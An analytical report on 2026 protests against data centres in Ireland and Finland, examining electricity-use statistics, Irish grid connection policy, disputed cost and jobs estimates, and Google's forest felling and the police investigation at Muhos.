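Leonard said that data centres already use almost a quarter of Ireland's electricity, and she was right. The Central Statistics Office, or CSO, publishes their metered consumption for every year since 2015:

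| Year | Data centres (GWh) | All other users (GWh) | Data centres' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 23,360 | 5% |
| 2016 | 1,482 | 23,874 | 6% |
| 2017 | 1,762 | 23,963 | 7% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 24,548 | 8% |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 24,015 | 9% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 24,025 | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 24,493 | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 24,551 | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 24,242 | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 24,930 | 22% |
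| 2025 | 7,663 | 25,324 | 23% |

In 2022, data centres used 18 per cent of Ireland's electricity, compared with about 4 per cent of the EU's. They account for more than three-quarters of the growth in Irish consumption since 2015. All other users together used only 8 per cent more in 2025 than in 2015. Households used 28 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2025, and urban households used 18 per cent, less than data centres did.

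The share is so high partly because Ireland is small and has little heavy industry. Its data centres drew an average of about 875 MW in 2025, less than the single one-gigawatt site that Rosa Curling warned of in Britain. In its call, the charity describes the 23 per cent as "the highest per capita in the world", but the figure is a share of national consumption, not an amount per person.

Electricity meters do not show which customers are data centres, so the CSO identifies them by searching for the names of known operators and checking which businesses use the most power. This may miss some small ones. The CSO also counts only meters on the mains network, according to the background notes to its *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025*. That leaves out Pure DC's data centre in west Dublin, which has its own gas-fired power plant and no connection to the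 national grid. Pure DC is also the company building Microsoft's towers in Amsterdam.

The energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), cites a forecast by the grid operator EirGrid that data centres' electricity demand will rise from 9,400 GWh in 2025 to 14,600 GWh in 2034, or 31 per cent of the national total. The CSO's metered figure for 2025 is almost a fifth lower than EirGrid's. The two bodies may define data centres differently, but the forecast for 2034 could also be too high.

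### How Dublin filled up

Ireland's data centre capacity grew from about 100 MW in 2010 to 1,543 MW in 2025, according to *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), which the accounting firm KPMG wrote for the Irish government. The report later became part of the dispute.

KPMG attributes the early investment to the mild climate, undersea cables to America and the rest of Europe, access to the EU market, available power and a friendly business environment, which presumably includes Ireland's low corporation tax. The big American technology companies were already there. Each new data centre then brought more cables and customers, which made building the next one more attractive.

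Of the 72 data centre buildings that KPMG counted, 69 are in or around Dublin, so Dublin's part of the grid came under strain long before the country as a whole ran short of power. The 32 hyperscale buildings have 88 per cent of the country's data centre capacity. KPMG's threshold for "hyperscale" is 10 MW for sites that a company runs for itself and 30 MW for rented sites, far lower than the Dutch threshold.

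### The halt that began in 2021

In November 2021 the CRU told the grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this suited the needs of the electricity system. They had to consider whether the site was in a part of the grid already short of capacity, whether the developer would bring its own generation or storage, and whether the data centre could cut its demand when asked. EirGrid then indicated that it did not expect to connect more data centres in the Dublin area until about 2028.

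The regulator never called this a moratorium and said one would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy. But the criteria were so strict that they amounted to a moratorium in practice, as the law firm William Fry argues in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

In 2022 South Dublin County Council went further and voted to ban new data centres in its development plan. Peter Burke, then a junior minister, overturned the ban on the grounds that it conflicted with national policy, according to *South Dublin County Council Passes Motion on Data Centre Moratorium* by People Before Profit, the left-wing party whose councillor had proposed the ban. Burke is now the enterprise minister and the government's main defender of data centres.

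Ireland has already tried something close to what the marchers want, and data centres' electricity use still rose by 91 per cent between 2021 and 2025. The halt applied only to new connection contracts, so companies that already had contracts kept building and added servers to their existing buildings. Growth slowed from 31 per cent in 2022 to 20 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in each of the next two years. The halt probably contributed to that, though the CSO's figures cannot show how much.

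A new halt on contracts would have the same weakness. KPMG counts another 300 MW that companies have contracted but not yet connected. With the existing 1,543 MW, that would come to

1,843 MW × 8,760 hours = about 16,100 GWh a year

at full load. EirGrid's forecast of 14,600 GWh, which assumes only the demand already under contract, would need the sites to run at about 90 per cent of that. In 2025 they ran at about 57 per cent. So data centres' consumption could almost double without a single new contract, and Leonard's second demand, for limits on existing facilities, may matter more than the moratorium itself.

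### What a new data centre must now do

The CRU ended the halt with a new connection policy on 12 December 2025. It replaces the 2021 direction and applies to all new applications from data centres but to no other industry, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). A developer can now get a connection in principle, on these conditions:

- Location: the grid operators must consider whether the area is already constrained, meaning that its lines and substations have little room for more demand.
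- Generation: a data centre that wants a connection of more than 10 MVA must provide new generation on or near the site that it can switch on when needed, as DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) explains. (MVA is the unit for grid connections, and for a data centre 1 MVA is close to 1 MW.) Storage counts too, and the plant must help to supply the wholesale market.
- Renewable electricity: a data centre of 1 MVA or more must meet at least 80 per cent of its annual demand with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026). "Additional" rules out buying the output of an old wind farm. Irish Examiner's *Data centres must get at least 80% of their energy from renewables* adds that developers have six years to build the new projects.

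Matheson also describes mandatory demand curtailment, which lets the grid operators order a customer to use less power in an emergency to prevent a blackout.

The generation condition addresses the problem that led to the halt. If a large data centre brings a power plant that can run on a windless winter evening, it should not leave the rest of the country short of electricity. The condition does less for the climate, because a plant that can run on demand for days will most likely burn gas for now. KPMG accepts that new data centres will depend on fossil fuels for backup until better storage or low-carbon plants exist at scale, and that expansion will therefore continue to cause emissions.

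The renewables condition is also weaker than it sounds. It is measured over a year, so a surplus from windy nights can offset gas power on calm ones. A data centre that connects in 2028 could also run until 2034 without meeting the 80 per cent requirement. Burke left this out when he defended the policy on the radio in June. In RTÉ's *Data centres a 'strategic opportunity' for Irish economy*, he says simply that 80 per cent of the power for new data centres has to come from renewable energy.

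Even so, these terms are tougher than those for the Plimsollweg towers in Amsterdam, where the developer only had to sign a contract before the grid filled up. However, the Irish conditions apply only to new applicants, so existing data centres and those that already have contracts stay under their earlier terms.

### Did data centres add €715 million to household bills?

The claim that data centres added €715 million to household electricity bills between 2015 and 2023 comes from *The Cost of Data Centres*, a study by Seán Fearon, an ecological economist at the Autonomous University of Barcelona. Friends of the Earth Ireland and Beyond Fossil Fuels commissioned the study and published it on 28 May 2026. Both groups wanted limits on data centres, so they had an interest in a high figure.

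The study models the wholesale market, where suppliers buy the power they sell to homes. Power stations offer electricity at different prices, and the market accepts the cheapest offers first until demand is met. The last offer accepted sets the price that every station receives. Wind and solar farms are nearly free to run and come first in this ranking, the merit order. Gas-fired stations come much later. Data centres use power day and night, so they raise demand in every hour and the market has to buy from more expensive stations.

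Fearon used hourly data for the nine years to examine residual demand, which is the demand left for other power stations to meet after wind and solar. The model estimates how the wholesale price rises with residual demand, and then how much lower the price would have been without the data centres' share. The difference is the "data centre price effect". Part of it comes from hours when, without the data centres, cheaper power would have been enough and gas would not have set the price.

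Spread over the period, the result is modest:

€715 million ÷ 9 years = about €79 million a year for all households,

€360 ÷ 9 years = €40 a year for the average household.

The two totals are consistent, since €715 million divided by €360 gives about two million households, roughly the number in Ireland. Households now use about 9,200 GWh a year, so the cost comes to slightly less than one cent per kilowatt-hour.

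But the extra cost did not fall evenly. People Before Profit's *Conor Reddy Slams 'Data Centre Levy' on Soaring Household Electricity Costs* gives €263 per household for 2021 to 2023 alone, or about €88 a year, which explains why RTÉ reported "about €90 a year" in recent years. That leaves only €97 for the six years before, or about €16 a year. Nearly three-quarters of the cost therefore comes from three years in which the price of gas soared, mainly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2022, the worst of them, Fearon puts the effect at 8.5 per cent of the average bill. (The Journal's *Ireland's data centre energy drain* gives €263 for the whole nine years, which must be a mistake: it would mean 2.7 million households.)

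Hardly anyone disputes that a large new source of demand can raise prices. The size of the effect is much less certain, because it depends on what Ireland's power system would have looked like without the data centres. A model of past prices most likely removes their demand but keeps the same power stations and wind farms, although companies might have built fewer of both. KPMG says hyperscale operators have signed a material share of Ireland's long-term contracts for renewable power, which help developers finance wind and solar farms. If some of those farms would not otherwise exist, the €715 million estimate is too high.

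The study also covers only wholesale costs, not the charges that pay for the grid. Including those charges could change the result in either direction, because data centres help to pay for the network but also require expensive reinforcements. In October 2025 Friends of the Earth complained that the regulator had proposed lower grid costs for data centres and higher ones for households. The total also excludes what shops and factories paid through higher prices, so the cost to all other customers would be larger.

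The campaigners overstated what the estimate shows. In its press release, *Data centres have drained €715 million from the Irish economy* (2026), Friends of the Earth Ireland treats the extra household cost as a loss to the country. But much of the extra money from higher wholesale prices goes to the owners of Irish power stations and wind farms, including the largely state-owned ESB. Only the part that pays for imported gas or goes to foreign owners leaves Ireland. The group also says that rapid growth has hit the poorest households hardest, presumably as a share of their income, since it puts their extra cost for 2021 to 2023 at €209, less than the average.

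The study states more cautiously that data centres "appear" to be raising prices and that its findings rest on assumptions, according to RTÉ's *Data centres may be leading to higher energy costs for households*.

Fearon estimates a further cost of €295 per household from 2025 to 2034 if data centres' demand grows slowly, €461 in a middle scenario and €644 if it grows fast, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report warns of higher energy costs in the next decade*. This is about €30 to €64 a year. The campaigners' total of €1.43 billion matches only the fast-growth scenario, and their figure of €1.6 billion also assumes another global energy shock. Leonard nevertheless said that households could lose the €1.6 billion "if current policies continue".

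There seems to be no other estimate for Ireland. FactCheckNI's *Energy on this island* cites research from other countries that data centres can raise consumer prices, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The government has not published its own figure.

Paul Lawless, a member of the Dáil for the small party Aontú, called the estimated €715 million cost a "hidden data centre tax". Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister and finance minister, replied on the day by warning against making data centres "the bogeyman" and pointing to the jobs and tax revenue they bring. He did not say the estimate was wrong. On the available evidence, data centres probably raised household bills, by tens of euros a year at most in normal times and perhaps by more than €100 in 2022, but the €715 million figure is a single modelled estimate that has not been independently checked.

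### 3,300 jobs or 876,000

The campaigners' figure of 3,300 direct jobs is accurate and almost certainly comes from the government's report. KPMG estimates that 3,253 people worked directly in running data centres in 2024 and projects 3,338 for 2025. That is about two jobs per megawatt, and 0.1 per cent of all employment in Ireland, as the charity says.

But it leaves out construction, which directly employed another 6,041 people in 2024. KPMG's total rises to 19,472 when it includes jobs at suppliers and at the shops and services where all these workers spend their wages. All these figures come from an economic model, since no one has counted the workers.

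Burke used the larger total and described it wrongly. The minister said on the radio that data centres employ about 19,500 people, 60 per cent of them in construction and 40 per cent in "direct jobs at the data centres". The split is about right, but the 40 per cent, or 8,316 jobs, also includes jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by workers' spending. Fewer than two in five of these 8,316 jobs are at the data centres.

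KPMG's largest estimate, in a separate category, was that data centres in Ireland "enabled" 876,000 jobs, or 32 per cent of national employment, in the six sectors that depend most on them. It estimated that they also enabled €104 billion of economic output a year and €14.6 billion in employment taxes. Harris cited almost the same figures in the Dáil and asked Lawless which services the state should cut if it lost the taxes. An editorial in The Irish Times (2026) said the figures "deserve scrutiny".

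They have little to do with a moratorium. The 876,000 people work with the help of existing data centres, which the marchers did not ask anyone to close. Many of the services could also run elsewhere. KPMG says two types of data centre need to be in Ireland to serve payments, emergency systems and regulated industries: smaller shared sites, known as retail colocation, and sites that companies run for their own use. KPMG counts 97 MW across the two types, about 6 per cent of the capacity.

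The better economic argument against a halt is about construction and foreign investment. If companies sign no new connection contracts, KPMG expects construction-related jobs to fall from 11,155 in 2024 to none by 2030. These jobs fell from 26,326 in 2020 to 7,714 in 2023, though the fall began before the halt. KPMG also argues that technology companies with their European headquarters in Ireland are more likely to stay if they can build data centres there. Irish Tech News' *ICT sector contributes €107.5 billion to the economy* reports a similar warning from a study commissioned by the trade body Digital Infrastructure Ireland. This may be true, but Ireland still exported €279 billion of computer services in 2024, the third full year of the halt, so any damage was not yet obvious.

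### Did the government's report mislead the public?

In its call to the march, the charity accused the government of "deliberately misleading us in their report on data centres". It was referring to the KPMG report, which cost €100,000. Burke published the report on 2 June 2026, five days after the study on household bills came out.

Lynn Boylan, a member of the European Parliament for the opposition party Sinn Féin, obtained the instructions given to the consultants KPMG through a freedom-of-information request. According to Boylan, KPMG was instructed to examine potential disadvantages of data centres, including their effect on electricity bills, but the published report left the bills out. *Government must fully publish data centre report, says Boylan* (Conlon, 2026) also reports a complaint that the instructions as a whole gave far more weight to benefits than to costs.

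Later documents showed that officials had asked for changes to a draft. Friends of the Earth Ireland lists what disappeared:

- an analysis of what the country gives up by putting data centres ahead of housing,
- a recommendation that the state set binding limits on how much water and energy data centres use,
- a warning about the spread of "non-critical" data centres, and
- effects on land use.

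*‘Nothing underhanded’ in department’s changes to data centre report, says Burke* (The Irish Times, 2026) gives the minister's reply from the end of August. He said that officials only made sure that the authors kept to their terms of reference, as anyone who pays for a report must. If Boylan describes those terms correctly, they covered disadvantages as well as benefits, and it is hard to see why a passage about housing fell outside them. It also looks bad that Burke had said on the day of publication that data centres do not compete with housing. He was talking about construction skills, but the draft's wider analysis of housing had already been removed.

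A careful reader would not think the report had weighed both sides. It openly states that it "is not a cost-benefit analysis", that it covers costs more narrowly than benefits, and that other bodies need to fill the gaps. It also acknowledges that data centres strain the grid and cause emissions.

Ministers gave the public a different impression. The Department of Enterprise's *Minister Burke publishes report on the economic value of data centres* (2026) calls the report independent, although a senior department official chaired its steering group, which also included the state agency that attracts foreign companies. Five days before publication, Harris used the report's largest number to answer a question about household bills, which the report does not examine. The government presented a one-sided document as if it settled the question, and the campaigners are right to object. It is harder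 to prove that the government did this "deliberately", because the public accounts of the documents show what officials wanted to remove but not why.

### The government's position

The government wants more data centres, spread more widely and closer to wind and solar farms. Its Large Energy User Action Plan of January 2026 would steer them to places with strong grid connections and renewable power, which should ease some of the pressure on Dublin. Burke argues that data centres will help to pay for offshore wind, and that emissions will fall from 2030.

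KPMG's support for this is conditional. It finds that data centres could grow after 2030 and still emit less than in 2030 if renewables supply at least 80 per cent of Ireland's electricity. The Climate Change Advisory Council, the state's official adviser, has warned that data centres risk "cannibalising" any increase in renewable capacity, so that new wind farms would power new servers while everyone else continued to rely on gas. Data centres added 690 GWh to electricity demand between 2024 and 2025, and Ireland has to add that much renewable generation each year just to stop their growth from increasing gas use.

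Friends of the Earth had taken its demand for a freeze to parliament in September (The Irish Times, *Data centre expansion ‘a runaway train taking Ireland away from climate targets’*, 2026), but the government did not change its policy. No minister appears to have replied publicly to the march, even though EU leaders came to Dublin to discuss AI six days later. The government also does not seem to have commissioned the cost-benefit analysis that the charity wants, which it could do without agreeing to a moratorium.

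## Finland: Google's expansion and the protests in Helsinki and smaller towns

Finland probably had more protesters than Ireland on 7 November, though they were spread over several towns. The organisers counted about 1,500 in Helsinki and 3,000 nationwide, compared with about 2,000 in Dublin.

The Helsinki march left the square beside the central railway station at one o'clock, passed Google's office on Arkadiankatu and ended at Parliament House, according to *Yli tuhat ihmistä marssi datakeskuksia vastaan* (2026) in the Finnish communist newspaper Tiedonantaja. Kaleva's *Yli tuhat ihmistä osoitti mieltä datakeskuksia vastaan Helsingissä* (2026) reports that police told the news agency STT that the march was peaceful and that at most 1,300 people were there at one time. The broadcaster Yle also gave 1,300, which Bloomberg repeated abroad, but Yle most likely got the figure from the police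 rather than from a separate count. The organisers may have counted people who joined for only part of the way, which would explain most of the difference between their figure and the police figure.

Sommer Ackerman, who coordinates a youth policy group at the Finnish Nature League, estimated that 500 people protested in Tampere and 150 in Oulu. With 1,500 in Helsinki, that makes 2,150. If the national total is right, the remaining 850 must have protested in Turku, Jyväskylä and any other towns, but nobody seems to have published counts for them. In *Stop datakeskuksille!*, local reporter Kontro (2026) described a crowd of more than a hundred in Oulu, which is consistent with Ackerman's estimate. Iiris Huotari used a megaphone to lead the crowd in chanting "The forests belong to us, not to companies!" Oulu is the nearest city to the site where Google had felled the most forest.

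### A freeze until the rules are ready

Environmental groups made up most of the organisers in Helsinki: the Finnish Nature League, Friends of the Earth Finland, the Forest Movement and Elokapina, the Finnish branch of Extinction Rebellion. The Union of Conscientious Objectors and a left-wing group called Emilia also took part, as did Datakeskukset kuriin ("Rein in the Data Centres"), a citizens' initiative that had begun collecting signatures in September. They asked the state to

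- freeze data centre projects until proper regulation is in place,
- coordinate permits nationally and limit the total number of data centres,
- impose heavy penalties on companies that destroy nature, and
- make sure that there is enough electricity and that its price does not rise.

Like the Irish freeze, this one has a condition for ending it. The demand for national coordination is more specific to Finland, where each municipality draws up its own land-use plans. Sakari Bister, an organiser of the initiative, complains in The Break—Down's *Finland's Data Centre Protests* (2026) that municipalities were approving data centres without considering the country's total electricity use. Many municipalities are short of money and may see a data centre as a last hope.

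"Nobody has asked us anything," Ackerman told STT. Protesters carried placards to demand an end to forest destruction, and one placard changed Finland's nickname from the land of a thousand lakes to a land of thousands of data swindles.

### The forest at Muhos

Much of this anger is about formerly state-owned land in Muhos, a municipality of about 9,000 people on the river Oulujoki. In November 2024 the state forestry agency, Metsähallitus, announced that it could sell Google land in Muhos and Kajaani, and stressed that building there would still require statutory land-use planning (Metsähallitus, 2024). The ministries it consulted saw no obstacle to the sale. Google paid €27 million, and Good News from Finland quotes the prime minister, Petteri Orpo, calling the deal "historic" in scale.

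Google's Finnish subsidiary, Tuike Finland, then began an environmental impact assessment, which the law requires before certain projects can go ahead. The official notice, Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus' *YVA-kuulutus* (2025), describes nine data centre buildings on 571 hectares about four kilometres from the centre of Muhos. Tuike Finland was considering cooling them either with towers fed by water from the Oulujoki or mainly with air. Residents had until 28 October 2025 to comment on the plan for the assessment. A sister project at Otanmäki, in Kajaani, about 100 kilometres to the south-east, was slightly ahead. Luonnonvarakeskus' *Kajaani-Otanmäki Palvelinkeskus -hankkeen YVA-arviointiohjelma* (2025) describes eight buildings on 405 hectares there.

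On 9 September 2026 Google (2026) announced that it would invest at least €13 billion in Finland in 2027 and 2028, its largest single investment in Europe. The money would go to Muhos, Kajaani, neighbouring Vaala and the company's existing data centre in Hamina, on the south coast. Bister recalls a press conference with smiling faces and cardboard trees.

Eight days later, the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation reported that Google had been felling trees. Forestry work at Muhos and Otanmäki had started months earlier, although neither site's assessment was finished, according to Kaleva's *Luonnonsuojeluliitto* (2026). Hanna Halmeenpää, who chairs the association's board, said the explanation was either gross incompetence at Tuike Finland or gross disregard for Finnish law, "or at worst both". The association asked the authorities to stop work at Muhos until the assessment was complete.

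Google later confirmed to Yle that it had felled 330 hectares at Muhos, 58 per cent of the project area, and just under 200 hectares at Otanmäki, almost half of the area there. Those shares seem high for "selective tree harvesting", the phrase the company used in its September announcement, when it promised to donate any profits to local initiatives.

All the estimates of the number of trees come from campaigners. InternetUA's *У Фінляндії розслідують вирубку лісу для датацентру Google* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, gives 250,000 at Muhos and 150,000 at Otanmäki. Both figures equal about 750 trees a hectare, so someone probably multiplied the area by a typical density. Bister gives 400,000 for Muhos alone, but that would mean more than 1,200 trees a hectare, so his figure is most likely the total for both sites.

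### Was the felling illegal?

A developer must complete an impact assessment before permanently converting more than 200 hectares of forest to another use, according to STT. Muhos is far above this limit. Otanmäki appears to be just below it, and in September the authorities still had to check the area there.

A data centre can fall under the assessment law because of its diesel generators as well as its area. Large sites have these generators for power cuts, and the law requires an assessment for any plant with a fuel capacity of 300 MW or more. According to a document on the environmental administration's site, ymparisto.fi, a project in the southern town of Forssa needed an assessment for this reason. The authority therefore treats the data centre as a power station, even though its generators almost never run. Google's northern projects may also reach this threshold, in which case Otanmäki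 would need an assessment regardless of how many hectares the company cleared.

Google almost certainly knew that the projects needed assessments, because it had started both assessments in 2025. It argues that the felling was a separate matter. Its spokesperson, Michiel Sallaets, first said that Google had cut trees on its own land in full compliance with the Forest Act. According to Demokraatti's *Esitutkinta ympäristön turmelemisesta Googlen datakeskustyömaalla* (2026), the company later said it had relied on forest-use declarations, the notices that Finnish owners file before felling timber, and on section 109 of the Building Act.

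This argument looks weak for Muhos. A forest-use declaration is meant for forestry, and Google was clearing ground for nine buildings. If a developer could fell and drain most of a site before the assessment, the assessment would describe a landscape that no longer existed, and the option of not building would lose much of its meaning. But no court seems to have ruled on the question yet, although some headlines call the felling illegal as if it were settled.

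The Finnish Supervisory Agency, which took over impact assessments from the regional authorities in January 2026, told Tuike Finland in October to stop preparatory work at both sites until the assessments were complete. AiSeek's *Finland Opens Criminal Probe After 330 Hectares Were Cleared* (2026), an automated news summary, dates this to 6 October. The Guardian calls it an order, while STT uses a milder Finnish verb, closer to "urged". By the end of the month Antti Järvinen, the head of Google in Finland, had apologised for the felling. He maintained that the company had acted on its best understanding of the law at the time.

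### The criminal investigation

The police investigation has so far been mainly about water, although the felling made the headlines. On 29 October the Oulu police announced that they suspected an environmental offence in the preparatory work at Muhos. Their preliminary information indicated shortcomings and unclear points in the ditching and water management. Kemppainen (2026), in *Oulun poliisille on tehty kaksi tutkintapyyntöä Googlen Muhos-hankkeesta*, had counted two requests for an investigation in mid-October. By the time of the announcement there were five, including one from the Supervisory Agency, and the police combined them into a single case. They expect to finish during 2027. Reports name Tuike Finland as the company in charge of the site but do not name any individual suspect.

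The agency had concluded that the methods in Tuike Finland's ditching notice could not reliably prevent harm to nearby waters. The company's own monitoring already showed signs of acidification, which the agency blamed on ditching, digging and drainage. The probable mechanism is well known around the Gulf of Bothnia, where some low-lying soils contain sulphides. These are harmless under water but form sulphuric acid when drainage lets air in. Rain then washes the acid, and the metals it dissolves, into streams. Planting new trees would not quickly undo this damage, so the harm to the water may turn out to be the more serious part of the case.

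Local officials knew of problems well before the public did. *Muhoksen kunta tiesi, että datakeskustyömaa oli vaikeuksissa hulevesien kanssa jo elokuussa* (Uusitalo, 2026) draws on documents that STT obtained through an information request. On 12 August the municipal manager, Kimmo Hinno, emailed a colleague that staff at Google's site had contacted the municipality about runoff problems caused by heavy rain. Hinno thought the municipality was probably responsible for draining the water safely. Four weeks later, Google's announcement quoted him on "a landmark moment" and the municipality's future in sustainable development.

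The same documents show that people at Google worried that following the authorities' guidance might delay the project. Bister says that emails and messages prove the company knew the law and felled the trees anyway. The worry about delay suggests that people there knew the official route would be slower, but it does not prove Bister's claim. The investigation may establish what people at Google understood about the felling itself.

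### Why companies build in Finland

Google is expanding into northern Finland mainly because of electricity. The region produces more power than it uses, and Asta Sihvonen-Punkka, the head of the grid operator Fingrid, said in the company's announcement that it had significant spare capacity for new consumers. A data centre near Oulu can use this electricity locally, so Fingrid does not have to build as many lines to carry it south. In Dublin and Amsterdam, by contrast, companies want to build where the grid is full.

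In Frances and Vens (2026), *Our blueprint for responsible clean energy growth in Finland*, two Google energy managers cite a study the company commissioned. It estimates that putting 1 GW of new demand in the Oulu–Kajaani region would save Finnish consumers €520 million over 20 years. Finland uses about 85,000 GWh a year, so the saving comes to

€520 million ÷ 20 years = €26 million a year,

€26 million ÷ 85,000 GWh = about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour.

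This is a tiny saving compared with building the same data centre in southern Finland. The comparison supports Google's choice of region but does not show whether consumers would be better off without the data centre.

The cold climate also helps, because outside air can do much of the cooling. In Hamina, Google cools its servers with seawater. Large plots are easy to find, and the state sold the plots in Muhos and Kajaani. Bister says the government was still considering tax reductions for data centre investments in the summer of 2026. It is unclear whether the government has since dropped the idea, and therefore how much tax now contributes to Finland's appeal.

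### How much of the boom exists

The Guardian reported that in late October the Finnish authorities were dealing with plans for 145 data centres. The Break—Down's introduction to its interview with Bister suggests that developers drew these up after Google's announcement, but he says that more than 140 were already public in September.

Hardly any of the best-documented projects are running:

| Site | Developer | Plan | Stage |
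|---|---|---|---|
| Hamina | Google | Existing campus, to be expanded | Running since 2011 |
| Muhos | Google | Nine buildings, 571 ha | 330 ha felled, assessment unfinished in October 2026 |
| Otanmäki, Kajaani | Google | Eight buildings, 405 ha | Just under 200 ha felled, assessment unfinished in October 2026 |
| Vaala | Google | Part of the €13 billion programme | Planned |
| Pyhäjoki | Hyperco Intelligence | One data centre | Assessment concluded June 2026 |
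| Ii | Valoa Networks | Five data centres, about 475 ha | Early assessment stage, July 2026 |

The Pyhäjoki project got furthest through the assessment. Lupa- ja valvontavirasto's *Ympäristövaikutusten arviointimenettelyn perusteltu päätelmä* (2026) gives the agency's conclusion on the main environmental effects. The permit authorities have to take this conclusion into account, but it is not itself a permit. Some of the early plans are big. The scheme in Ii, on the coast north of Oulu, would need up to four 400-kilovolt power lines, according to Luonnonvarakeskus' *Ympäristövaikutusten arviointiohjelma, Valoa Networks, Hervan datakeskus, Iin kunta* (2026).

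A figure of €80 billion has circulated for all the planned investment, but no traceable list of projects supports it. Google's €13 billion would be about a sixth of that total. The rest presumably includes many plans that have neither a customer nor a permit, since developers can announce a data centre cheaply and reserve land long before they decide to build.

The same uncertainty weakens the campaigners' most alarming figure. Bister says that data centres could by some estimates triple Finland's energy consumption. If he means electricity, tripling it would take another 170,000 GWh a year:

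170,000 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 19.4 GW,

19.4 GW ÷ 145 data centres = about 134 MW each.

Each of the 145 would have to draw more power, day and night, than the full grid connection of the Microsoft towers in Amsterdam can supply. Some of the planned sites are that big, but developers are very unlikely to build all of them and run them at that level.

### What the host towns expect

The mayors of all four host municipalities welcomed Google's plans. Ilari Soosalu, the mayor of Hamina, has the best evidence, because his town has had a Google data centre since 2011. Google bought a disused paper mill there in 2009 and has invested €3.5 billion. About 400 people worked full-time at the site in 2024, and Google says it had more than 600 Finnish suppliers between 2023 and 2025.

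For the new programme, Google expects

- an average of €3.6 billion a year added to Finland's GDP during construction in 2027 and 2028,
- more than 37,000 jobs in the same period, about 16,000 of them in construction, and
- 7,000 jobs a year once the data centres are running.

The GDP figure is more than half of the €6.5 billion a year that Google plans to spend. That is possible, but optimistic if much of the money goes on imported chips. The 7,000 permanent jobs include those at suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where employees spend their wages. At Hamina's ratio of jobs to investment, €13 billion would create

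€13 billion ÷ €3.5 billion × 400 = about 1,500 jobs

at the data centres themselves. The real number may be lower, because AI chips make a data centre more expensive without requiring many more staff. Still, several hundred lasting jobs would matter a great deal to a place the size of Muhos, much more than the same number would in Dublin.

Tax income is probably the bigger attraction for local councils. Finnish municipalities collect property tax and receive a share of corporation tax, but none of the mayors quoted by Google estimated how much a data centre would bring in. Google put its own contributions at €31 million over four years for community projects in the four municipalities, or just under €2 million a year each if shared equally. It has set aside €10 million of the total for research and innovation, which leaves the towns less to spend on ordinary needs.

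Reusing waste heat is an advantage in Finland, where many towns heat their buildings through a shared network of hot-water pipes. Google says its heat recovery in Hamina is designed to cover 80 per cent of the local network's annual needs. A measured result would be more convincing than a design figure, but few data centres elsewhere can offer anything similar.

Reusing the heat would be harder in Muhos. Google promises only that its new European data centres will be ready for heat recovery, not that they will have a customer for the heat. Even a 100 MW data centre at full load would give off almost 876 GWh of heat a year, far more than the 9,000 people in Muhos could use. Using most of it would probably require a pipe to Oulu, more than 30 kilometres away.

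### Google's promise on electricity prices

Google promises that its new demand will not raise electricity prices for Finnish households. No comparable promise appears in the Dublin or Amsterdam disputes. Google intends to keep its promise mainly through a 22-year contract with the energy company Fortum for power from the Loviisa nuclear plant, which supplies 10 per cent of Finland's electricity. Google says that the plant could not have run beyond 2030 without Fortum's life-extension programme, and that the contract gives Fortum the steady income to pay for it.

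How far this protects households depends on whether Fortum would have kept Loviisa open without the deal. Fortum already had a €1 billion programme to run the plant until 2050, although decisions on about €700 million of it were still pending, according to a footnote in the blueprint by Frances and Vens. Bister says that Google will take half of the plant's output, which would be roughly 4,000 GWh a year. If Fortum would have kept the plant open anyway, Google is buying existing power that other customers could have used. If Fortum would have closed it, the deal looks good for other customers, because they still get the other half. The truth is probably somewhere between the two. The contract also covers upgrades that will add some capacity.

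The climate and environment minister, Sari Multala, said in Google's announcement that such a long-term agreement helps to ensure new generation. Her description fits Google's wind contracts better than its nuclear one. The wind contracts cover 629 MW of new wind farms, some of which already operate, and Google says its contracts have so far added more energy to the Finnish grid than the company has used. Google and Fortum are still only discussing new reactors at Loviisa.

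The data centres' demand matters most in cold, windless weeks, when heating demand is high, wind farms generate little and electricity prices in Finland rise sharply. Google points to a 94 MW battery near Kajaani, but most grid batteries run down within hours. Reducing the data centres' consumption at such times would help more. Google tried this in Hamina during the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023, and it has promised to explore the idea for the new sites.

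### Did the felling turn public opinion?

*MT-kysely* (Tuominen, 2026) reported in June, before Finns had heard of the felling, that a majority wanted to restrict data centre construction. In the poll, by the farming newspaper Maaseudun Tulevaisuus, supporters of the Left Alliance were keenest on restrictions. Rural people were more favourable to data centres than others, perhaps because they stand to gain the jobs and tax income, but the Muhos case could have changed their minds since.

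On 15 September Suomenmaa's *Kysely* (2026) reported a second poll, in which more than 70 per cent of Finns viewed data centre projects favourably if electricity generation was secured. The condition in the question removes one of the main objections, so this result need not contradict the first poll. People could easily support both a law to restrict data centres and data centres that bring their own power.

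Both polls came out before 17 September, so neither can show how the felling affected opinion. Signatures are better evidence. Bister's group launched its initiative two days before the news broke, and Common Dreams' *Finnish Petition Demands Data Center Regulation After Google Felled 250,000 Trees* (2026) reported more than 96,400 signatures by 22 October, very probably for the same initiative. According to Bister, dozens of local petitions followed, from people as different as art students in the city and older couples in the rural east. The felling probably did more to mobilise people who were already uneasy than to change supporters' minds. It also gave them a grievance they could show with an aerial photograph of the site, without a forecast of electricity demand.

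Finland's Parliament must consider any citizens' initiative that gathers 50,000 signatures, and this one easily qualifies. Parliament does not have to pass the proposal, and the initiative will lapse if Parliament has not dealt with it before the election in April 2027. Orpo's government welcomed Google's investment and said that attracting more remained a top priority. It is unclear what the government plans to change in the law, or when. The protesters want a limit on the number of data centres and national coordination of permits. Both would need political decisions, because the existing assessment procedure examines only one project at a time.

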